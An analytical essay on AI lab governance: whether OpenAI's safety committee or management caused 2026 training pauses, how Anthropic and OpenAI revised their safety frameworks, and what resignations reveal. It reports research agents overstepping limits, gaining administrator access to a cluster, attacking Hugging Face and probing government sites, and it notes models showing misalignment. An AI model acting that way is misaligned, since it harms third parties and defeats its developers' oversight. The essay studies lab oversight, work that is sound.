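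The August announcements did not mention the committee, which is weak evidence that it did not order the slowdown. OpenAI had been willing to name the committee four weeks earlier, and with the attorneys general watching, it had a reason to show that its oversight worked. But announcing that the committee had forced a halt would have meant admitting that management wanted to continue, and lawyers might have advised against that while officials were investigating.

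Suppose, for illustration, that an observer initially thought there was a 25% chance that the committee had forced the August slowdown. She might put the chance of finding no mention of the committee at 40% if it had forced the slowdown and 80% if management had decided. Finding no mention would then lower her estimate to 14%. She should count the August announcements as a single piece of evidence.

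Outsiders may learn more about the committee from the weeks before 21 July than from the pauses. An internal team had seen the agents' messages, but nobody stopped the tests permanently. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. A committee that depends on management for its briefings is unlikely to have known more than those leaders did. If the committee knew nothing, the mechanism failed because the committee was not informed. If it was told, it would have to explain why testing resumed on 7 July.

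A defender can reply that no part-time committee should be following software outages, and that its job is to judge models before release. That accurately describes the committee's explicit power, but it also means that the most dangerous event in OpenAI's history happened outside what the committee was monitoring, with a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

### Other things that could have stopped the work

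Part of the July shutdown can be explained without a safety body. Agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and any company that finds an intruder in its systems will shut some of those systems down. The longer pauses, the extra monitoring and the withheld model are harder to explain as an ordinary response to a break-in.

A written rule could also cause a lab to pause or withhold a model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level. If managers stopped because a policy required it, then a governance mechanism did work, but it was the policy rather than the committee.

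The rule probably did not start the pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so the pause had probably begun by 4 August. The company did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August, although early test results may already have worried people. The rule may well explain the later restrictions on Astra. OpenAI has not given the pause's exact dates, which would settle whether the rule could have started it.

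The same dates weaken some political explanations. TechSpot asked how far a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the August slowdown, but Sanders posted it on 10 August. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI on 10 September, too late to explain the August slowdown but ten days before the next pause. However, lawmakers were already stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Lieu's website. President Trump, by contrast, said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

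The lab faced legal exposure from the moment Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They object to calling agents "rogue" because it draws attention away from managers' decisions. A company in this position has good reason to stop whatever caused the harm, whether or not it has a safety committee.

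It is less clear that the law required OpenAI to stop work on Astra. California's SB 53 penalizes a lab for breaking its own published safety framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document for that purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies mainly to models it has released. Not For Private Gain says the promise to stop development at the Critical level appears only in the older Preparedness Framework. If so, SB 53 would not clearly have penalized OpenAI for breaking that promise, which is some evidence that fear of the law was not the main reason it stopped.

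Employees had several ways to influence these decisions. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, accused the leading labs of racing recklessly, and his warning spread widely. Beaumont's report gives researchers' concerns as the reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, so staff are the best-documented cause of that decision. Staff and management did not always agree. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports a public dispute in October over the dismissal of people who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

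OpenAI was also short of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing a training run could free chips for paying customers, so the shortage might have made the September pause easier to accept. It is a poor explanation for the August pause, because the sign-up freeze came two weeks after the largest run restarted, and the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in the summer uses additional computing power equal to about 20% of the model activity it monitors.

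OpenAI may also have paused the model to protect its reputation. It is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and another incident like the one involving Hugging Face would worry investors. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before Altman's keynote to software developers and a White House meeting of AI executives, which would suit a company seeking publicity, though OpenAI may not have chosen the day, since The Wall Street Journal broke the story. If the pause began on 20 September, as OpenAI says, the company waited five days to announce it, and a company pausing for publicity would probably have announced it sooner.

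Executives may simply have thought stopping was right. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Altman's remark that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued aims their developers did not intend. By September, both Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supported a coordinated slowdown across the industry. Their remarks are consistent with real caution, but people also tend to speak well of a pause they have ordered.

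Anthropic is a useful comparison because it has a trust that elects directors but nothing quite like OpenAI's committee. Nolan (2026) reported at the start of September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents. Two weeks earlier, Axios had reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. When two labs with different governance mechanisms respond to similar incidents in the same way, the incidents are more likely to be the cause than either mechanism. A lab with no such mechanism would be an even better comparison.

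### Records that would tell the causes apart

Several of these causes may each have been enough to bring about the August pause. In that case, the committee could have voted for the pause and still made no difference, because Altman would have ordered it anyway. Minutes showing that everyone agreed could not rule this out.

| Possible cause | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
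| The committee | Minutes in which it asks for a halt that managers had not planned | A first briefing dated after the halt |
| Executives' own judgement | An order to stop from before anyone else had objected | A launch or restart plan that they defended until somebody overruled them |
| Staff | Written objections, followed by a changed date | Objections that arrived after the decision |
| Legal exposure and lawmakers | Lawyers' advice to stop | A halt that began before anyone raised the legal risk |
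| Computing limits | Chips moved from training to paying customers | Chips left idle or moved to security testing |
| Reputation before a listing | Press or investor staff in the meeting that decided | A halt that the company kept quiet |

A recorded disagreement would be stronger evidence than anything else on this list. For GPT-6.1 Astra, a record that the Safety Advisory Group recommended launching, Altman approved, and the committee then refused would all but prove that the committee was the cause. If the advisory group recommended waiting and Altman agreed the same afternoon, the committee probably had no direct part in the decision.

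Dates are easier to disclose than meeting minutes and reveal fewer commercial secrets. OpenAI could publish when each halt began, when the committee learned of the problem, and when, if ever, it approved a restart. The restart dates matter because managers have most reason to hurry at the end of a pause. In August OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but did not name the people. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the committee has to sign those documents, each one will provide a dated record of its involvement.

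The restructuring terms require OpenAI Group to report every year on its progress toward its mission, and it could publish this evidence there. Not For Private Gain has asked it to describe when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed a model. It has also asked for the contract's wording on "safety and security" and an account of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general is investigating the attack and is a party to the memorandum, so that office has an unusually good claim to ask for the committee's minutes.

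### What did the restraint cost?

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. Known dates give a partial measure of the delays. The two-week pause and the September pause total about 25 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October, although they covered different work. If the largest run had been on hold since the incident became public, it lost 38 days. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public release date when OpenAI withheld it, so outsiders cannot say how late it was.

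The pause looks like a smaller sacrifice when judged by its effect on OpenAI's products. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of concluding that the model might be Critical, and demand was so high that the company had to turn some subscribers away. Its existing models stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic, its closest rival, had also paused, so OpenAI's competitive position suffered less than if it had paused alone.

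The cost of a delay should be measured against the cost of carrying on. After July, carrying on meant risking another break-in, more investigations and perhaps a court order to stop, so even someone who cared only about profit might have chosen a month's delay. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is ambiguous in the same way, because customers don't want agents that exceed their instructions either. Safety and commercial interest partly agreed, so these decisions were easier than the length of the delays suggests.

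If the pauses did set the lab back, though, that would be strong evidence that its safety work is not just for show, because a lab that was putting on a show would be unlikely to accept weeks of lost training. The loss would not help distinguish a working committee from a cautious management, since either could accept it. If an observer thinks each would accept such a pause half the time, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is exactly 1, however much training was lost.

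### The case for the committee and the case for management

The committee may have caused the pause because executives expected it to request a delay. By May 2026, management had accepted every delay the committee is known to have requested. Executives preparing Astra would have expected more such requests, and had good reason to fix the model's security before a review. OpenAI also announced what Fortune calls its first safety pause in development less than ten months after the attorneys general secured the committee's present powers. The company chose to disclose that it had kept the committee informed from the first days after the attack.

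This argument is plausible, but more capable models arrived during the same ten months, and their arrival explains the timing just as well. The argument is also weaker for training runs than for releases. Executives would have had less reason to expect an objection to a training run, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee can stop one, and it had apparently not prevented the tests of May to July.

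Simpler evidence supports the view that cautious managers, rather than a safety committee, caused the halts. Every account that gives a reason for a halt cites an incident, a test result or a researcher's worry, and the only official Beaumont quotes on GPT-6.1 Astra works for the company. OpenAI had also restrained a model before the Hugging Face story broke. On 20 July, it described replaying situations in which an internal model had misbehaved, to check new monitoring before putting the model back into use. Anthropic's similar pause, under a different governance mechanism, also supports this view.

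Calling these managers cautious needs some qualification. They resumed testing on 7 July without understanding what their agents had been doing, and they launched Astra less than two months after the attack. They seem to respond seriously once something has gone wrong, which is a virtue, but a different one from the foresight that a safety committee is supposed to add.

On the present record, management's response to the incidents explains the August and September pauses better than the committee does. The chance that the committee forced either pause is roughly one in ten. The chance that it forced the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra is higher, perhaps one in five, because the committee has explicit power to withhold a release and Kolter has described it doing so before. It is more likely still that executives acted partly because they expected the committee to object, but this is the hardest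 possibility to check because the evidence would be in drafts and conversations from before any meeting.

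## What does a change to a written safety policy show?

Pauses and boardroom fights are rare, and outsiders often hear about them late. Labs revise their safety frameworks much more often, and they date and publish the new versions. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from the last three months. It also provides marked-up copies of several versions, showing what changed.

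A revision gives outsiders a little of the missing evidence about what the company would have done under the old policy, because the old text records what it had promised to do. If the company drops a rule and then does something the rule would have forbidden, it might not have done so had the rule stayed in place.

A company may loosen a rule because it binds, meaning that following it would make the company do something it would rather not do, or because it was a bad rule. People often discover that a rule is bad only when they have to follow it. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to test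 less would have said the same.

### Seven facts to record

Recording the same facts about every revision makes it harder to see only what one expects to see.

| What to record | Suggests the company loosened a rule because it was binding | Suggests the company corrected a bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the change | Looser only where the company was struggling | Follows the stated reason, even where that makes the policy stricter |
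| Notice | In force on the day of publication | A draft published for comment |
| Time before the next launch | Days | Months |
| Whether the old rule was about to bind | Yes, and the company had not met it | No, or the company had already met it |
| Who approved the change | The managers whose work the rule restricts | A body that could have refused |
| Dissent | None on record | Objections on record, with answers |
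| How outsiders learned of it | They found it themselves | The company announced it and showed the old wording |

Judging whether a revision made the policy stricter or looser takes the most work, since one revision can loosen some clauses and tighten others. Ideally, two people would separately classify each change in the marked-up text before reading the company's explanation. They should also work from the company's own text, because news reports can describe a change differently. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was "rewriting the whole thing", but OpenAI had written only that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework.

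Labs launch models so often that a policy revision can fall shortly before a launch by coincidence, so the time between the two needs a baseline. If a lab launches a model every $L$ days and revises its policy on unrelated dates, the chance that a revision falls within the $d$ days before a launch is about $d/L$. For a window of eight days, that chance is about 13% with a launch every 60 days and 27% with a launch every 30 days.

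| Change | Direction | Timing | Was the old rule about to bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0, October 2024 | Mixed | One week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, for the testing interval |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Looser | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure | Two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out a danger threshold | Probably, within a few model generations |
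| Anthropic, version 3.2, April 2026 | Stricter | In the month the trust's directors became a majority | No |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Mixed | One day before the model o3 | Not for o3 |
| OpenAI, planned rewriting, August 2026 | Stricter in practice, with the new text still to come | Eleven days after OpenAI's warning about Astra | It was already binding |

The companies announced all six changes themselves. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. No public record shows a director or trustee of either company objecting to a change.

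### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that could help people with fairly modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It includes protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as employees working for a foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. On 22 May it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3.

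Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons risk comes from many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that only a few employees might be capable of stealing a model. A suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic could not meet the old standard in time for the launch.

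The timing is only modest evidence for the suspicious reading, because a company about to apply a standard for the first time would read it closely and might find real mistakes.

The content of the change is more informative. Anthropic had already rewritten its ASL-3 requirements in October 2024, and it explained the 2025 change without citing anything it had learned since. Its point about jailbreaks also applies to theft by outsiders, whom the standard still covered. Only its point about the small number of capable employees is specific to insiders. The change fits with Anthropic having lowered the standard to what it could meet, although a company might also reasonably decide that guarding against its own staff costs a lot and adds little protection.

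On 31 March, before the same launch, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise would have come due with its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that it dropped the promise because dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and the same revision added a new threshold for weapons development. So in the eight weeks before the launch, Anthropic relaxed two requirements that the launch would have brought into force. Both changes may have come out of one internal review, so they should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

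The approaching launch seems somewhat more likely than not to have prompted the change to the security standard. A security assessment from early May 2025 could settle the matter by showing whether Anthropic already met the old standard. If it did, Anthropic did not need the change to launch Opus 4. If it didn't, Anthropic had to delay the launch, break its policy or amend the policy.

### The commitment to pause

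Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original wording, under which the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

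Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities are in the second group, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

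Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models came out before such studies ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since the research organization RAND had judged its highest standard of model security "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

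In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the change as Anthropic giving up on firm barriers to releasing models and relying instead on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still thinks retreating openly shows more integrity than silently breaking the commitment later or quietly changing the policy just before a release.

The timing does not help to choose between these readings, because it is about equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of about 1). On 10 February, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A company trying to escape its promises would change them before they became burdensome, and Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

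A more specific prediction follows from Anthropic's argument about rivals. If pausing alone is pointless because competitors would carry on, the promise to pause should survive where competitors are far behind or equally careful. Anthropic did keep the promise in those cases, which a company that only wanted to get rid of it would have had less reason to do. But keeping it constrains Anthropic little, because several labs release models of similar strength, so a clear lead may never arise, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. The explanation therefore passes what is known in process tracing as a hoop test, which means it remains plausible but isn't confirmed.

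Earlier versions of the policy also count against Anthropic's account, because they already let it relax its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the stricter promise and used the exception when necessary. Anthropic might reply that it would rather warn people early than invoke an exception during a crisis.

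Anthropic's later conduct is only weak evidence of how the change affected its willingness to pause. It paused some training in the summer of 2026, when its policy no longer contained the old commitment, so dropping the commitment did not end that willingness. But the pause followed security incidents, and OpenAI was slowing down too. Nobody has seen whether Anthropic would pause alone before anything had gone wrong, which is the case the old commitment was meant to cover.

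### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 removed mainly restrictions on Anthropic's actions and added mainly requirements that the company explain itself. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. A public roadmap sets out the company's safety goals.

Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as firm commitments, but it promises to try not to weaken a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. Outsiders can use the same coding scheme to check whether it keeps that promise. The first change, in April 2026, was a good one by this measure, because Anthropic had already met the goal it replaced. That goal was to launch ambitious security research projects, and the new ones are more detailed goals for those projects.

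The new policy also gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in some decisions about models. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the trust. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This appears to give the trust a veto when competition is most likely to distort Anthropic's judgement.

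The veto is fragile, though. The policy does not say who decides when that argument plays a "major role", and in practice the executives who prepare the report are likely to decide. The policy can also change without the trust's agreement, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees could object to losing their veto but could prevent it only through the directors they choose.

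Version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, strengthened the trust's position. It lets the trustees request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it requires the company to brief them regularly. Directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board that month. Perhaps the trustees had asked for these changes when the company consulted them about version 3.0, or perhaps management offered them to answer its critics. Correspondence between the trustees and management from February to April would show which. Proof that the trustees demanded the changes and management resisted would be much better evidence that the trust works than the changes themselves.

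### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI adopted its first framework in December 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes it in the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* as limiting deployment and development according to risk. Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

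The two versions measured different things, so this change is less clearly a loosening than it sounds. The 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under Version 2, OpenAI classifies a model by its capabilities and then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model with dangerous capabilities and good safeguards might therefore have been "medium" under the old framework and "High" under the new one. OpenAI could have released it under either, so a coder who compared only the labels would get the direction of the change wrong.

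Other parts of version 2 did loosen the framework. OpenAI stopped treating manipulation as one of the framework's risks and said it would deal with it through its terms of service and by monitoring use of its models. It also added a clause, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

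OpenAI defends the clause by arguing that a safeguard does less good once a similar model is available elsewhere without it. Critics can answer that the clause lets the least careful lab lower everyone's standards. The 2025 text fits both views, since either a sincere company or an opportunistic one could have written those conditions. What OpenAI does when it has the opportunity to use the clause would test the two views. If OpenAI's account is right, it should make a public acknowledgement before it weakens any safeguard. When OpenAI explained its slowdown in August 2026, it did not invoke the clause, but it was adding safeguards at the time and did not need it.

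OpenAI launched o3 the day after publishing version 2. This is the shortest gap between a policy change and a launch among the cases here from either company. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old limit would probably not have blocked o3, which OpenAI judged to be below the High threshold in every category. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology three months later.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman said the new version explained more clearly than the old one how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he found that it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so he didn't consider it much of a commitment. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

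The cyber threshold was the relevant one in August 2026. On 18 August, eleven days after warning that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. If OpenAI were rewriting the rule before launching the model, as a suspicious reader might expect, we would expect it to have raised the threshold or found that Astra fell just short.

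OpenAI did neither. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI had also tightened its practices before changing the text. It had extended its automated monitoring from only the training and internal use it considered most risky to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. It expected staff to pause the work if the monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. These facts fit a company correcting rules that had proved too narrow much better than they fit a company escaping its rules.

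However, Stein-Perlman's complaint limits what they prove. The framework let OpenAI decide how good its safeguards had to be, so the company could declare Astra Critical and still launch it within two weeks. It had little need to amend such a flexible rule. This is a reason not to judge labs by how often they revise their policies. Anthropic's early policy set fixed intervals and named attackers, which made it easier to violate, so it needed more amendments.

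By late September the new rules were still unfinished. In its proposal for structured safety documents, OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Once OpenAI publishes a final text, readers can compare it with the measures announced in August. If the 30-minute rule is missing, OpenAI should have to explain why.

### Did OpenAI break up its preparedness team?

A company can weaken a policy without changing its text by moving or losing the people who carry it out. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks. The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

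The two accounts differ less than the headlines do. OpenAI's spokesperson described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that the Financial Times had also described senior staff taking over separate areas, and that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Engadget apologized for its first version of the story, and its *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

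It matters more whether anyone still has the job of considering all the risks together than whether three leaders with a common boss count as a "team". Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team had that job. Jain could do it, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and the company did not name a successor to Scandinaro in its statement.

CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, justified the reorganization by promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the team's leader changed, unless he was describing a wider reorganization. The critical interpretation is that OpenAI was cutting costs and distractions before selling shares. According to Engadget's original story, OpenAI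 called the change "streamlining" and Altman had told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT.

| Explanation | What it predicts about timing | What it predicts about content |
|---|---|---|
| Closer integration | A change soon after an incident that exposed gaps between research and safety | Safety staff involved earlier in training, with no loss of testing |
| Streamlining before a listing | A change alongside cuts to other projects | Fewer staff, shorter tests and a leader's job left empty |

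The timing fits both, since OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and was also cutting projects, including its video app Sora. The content slightly favors integration. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, and within weeks OpenAI expanded its monitoring and published its assessment of Astra, so people were still doing the work. However, the previous head of safety systems had just left, and one of the Financial Times' sources described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough. The evidence suggests that preparedness work continued but lost its separate leadership. Outsiders would learn more from headcounts before and after July, and from the name of whoever now signs the combined risk assessment, than from further debate over the word "disbanded".

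Reporters also revealed an earlier reorganization in 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the news that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere. Labs publish changelogs for their policies but not for their organization charts. Outsiders therefore hear mainly about reorganizations that someone was upset enough to report to a journalist, so the known ones are a biased sample.

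### What approval says about a board

Anthropic's procedure requires the board to approve any change to its policy, including a loosening. Even an independent board should approve a loosening when the old rule was wasteful or wrong, so approval alone doesn't prove that the directors have come to serve the managers they are supposed to oversee. Removing a useless test may even make the public safer if engineers then spend the time on a better one.

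How much an approval should count against a board depends on how often the proposed loosenings are justified. Suppose that 60% are. A working board approves 95% of the justified ones and, because it sometimes makes mistakes, 20% of the others. It therefore approves

$$0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.2=0.65$$

of all proposals. A captured board approves 98%. The likelihood ratio is 0.65/0.98, or about 0.66, so a single approval lowers a 30% belief that the board works to 22%. If only 20% of the proposals were justified, the belief would fall to 13%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who disagree about the merits of a change will also disagree about what its approval says about the directors.

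A refusal would be far more informative. On the same figures, a working board rejects 35% of proposals and a captured one 2%, so one refusal would raise the probability that the board works from 30% to 88%. An amendment that management opposed would be nearly as informative. Neither company has published a rejected or amended proposal. Because the published versions show every approved change but no refusals, a long list of approved changes should count for less than it seems to.

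Directors can also approve a bad change without being captured. To judge the 2025 security change, they had to know how an employee might steal a model and how the company would notice. Most directors would have had to rely on the security staff, who knew both the risk and how hard the old standard was to meet. If those staff said the risk was small, even an independent board might have agreed. The directors' briefing papers would help distinguish poor information from capture. A serious paper would have included an estimate of the risk from insiders, an assessment of whether Anthropic could meet the old standard by 22 May, and the consequences of waiting until it could.

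## What could staff testimony, audits and drills add?

Companies' briefing papers rarely become public, but some former employees describe what they saw. Outside assessors have also started working inside the labs. A company that wanted people to trust its governance could also produce evidence deliberately, without waiting for a crisis.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. Five days later his posts had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

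David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, left OpenAI a few weeks later. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he said that the company moves too fast from one launch to the next to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". His radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, publicized his charge of a broken culture but added no new evidence.

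OpenAI told Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Fortune (2026) reported that neither company immediately commented on Coxon's posts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that the company "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

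Amodei's reply makes Coxon's general warning more credible, because Amodei was preparing to sell shares and had a strong commercial reason to disagree. But the warning was about an industry in a race. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon would have had little chance to learn what Anthropic's trustees said to management, or whether anyone listened, so his resignation is only weak evidence of whether the trust works.

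Robinson was better placed, because someone who writes launch reports would probably know when a launch date moved and which findings arrived late. His three and a half years at OpenAI also included the restructuring of October 2025, which gave the Safety and Security Committee its present powers. When Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web. Robinson's complaint, made a year after the restructuring, is much the same. If the committee had slowed launches much, he would probably have noticed. His complaint is only modest evidence against the committee, because it might stop the one launch that matters without slowing the others.

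A narrow factual statement would be more useful than either man's verdict. Zico Kolter testified under oath that his committee twice formally asked for a delay. That reveals more about the committee than "the culture is broken" does, and lawyers could question him on it. Robinson could add a lot by naming one launch and giving the dates when a worrying result reached his draft and when the committee saw it. Other people could then confirm or contradict him.

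### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

A large lab will produce a public resignation in most years however well it is run. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaving with a public warning if the lab is careful, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is careless. The chance of at least one such exit is then

$$1-0.999^{2000}\approx 86\% \quad\text{(careful)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.997^{2000}\approx 99.8\% \quad\text{(careless)}$$

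The year's first resignation in public protest is almost no evidence, because it is only about 1.2 times as likely at the careless lab as at the careful one. The number of such resignations is more informative. The careful lab would average two a year and the careless lab six, so five in a year would be more than four times as likely at the careless lab.

That holds only if people decide independently, and they often don't. Robinson's essay appeared 25 days after Coxon's posts, and those posts may have made it easier to write. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's exit as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023, but that list covers several companies and includes an open letter that more than 1,100 employees signed in July.

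Employees who think their lab is reckless are also more likely to leave, so leavers' accounts are gloomier than the average view inside. Some leavers have a grievance or a job at a rival. Coxon had fewer such motives than most, since he said he was leaving the industry, and he told Solender and Curi that he left before any of his equity had vested. The first of it was due to vest two months later. Giving up that much money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

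Employees who stay have the opposite bias. Their shares lose value if the public loses confidence in the company, and they have signed confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticize the company. It dropped the threat after Vox published the terms. Later that year, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI.

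Criticism from people who stay therefore deserves extra weight. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who works on supervising models at Anthropic, both backed Coxon while still employed there. Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which suggests that worry is not limited to junior or disgruntled staff.

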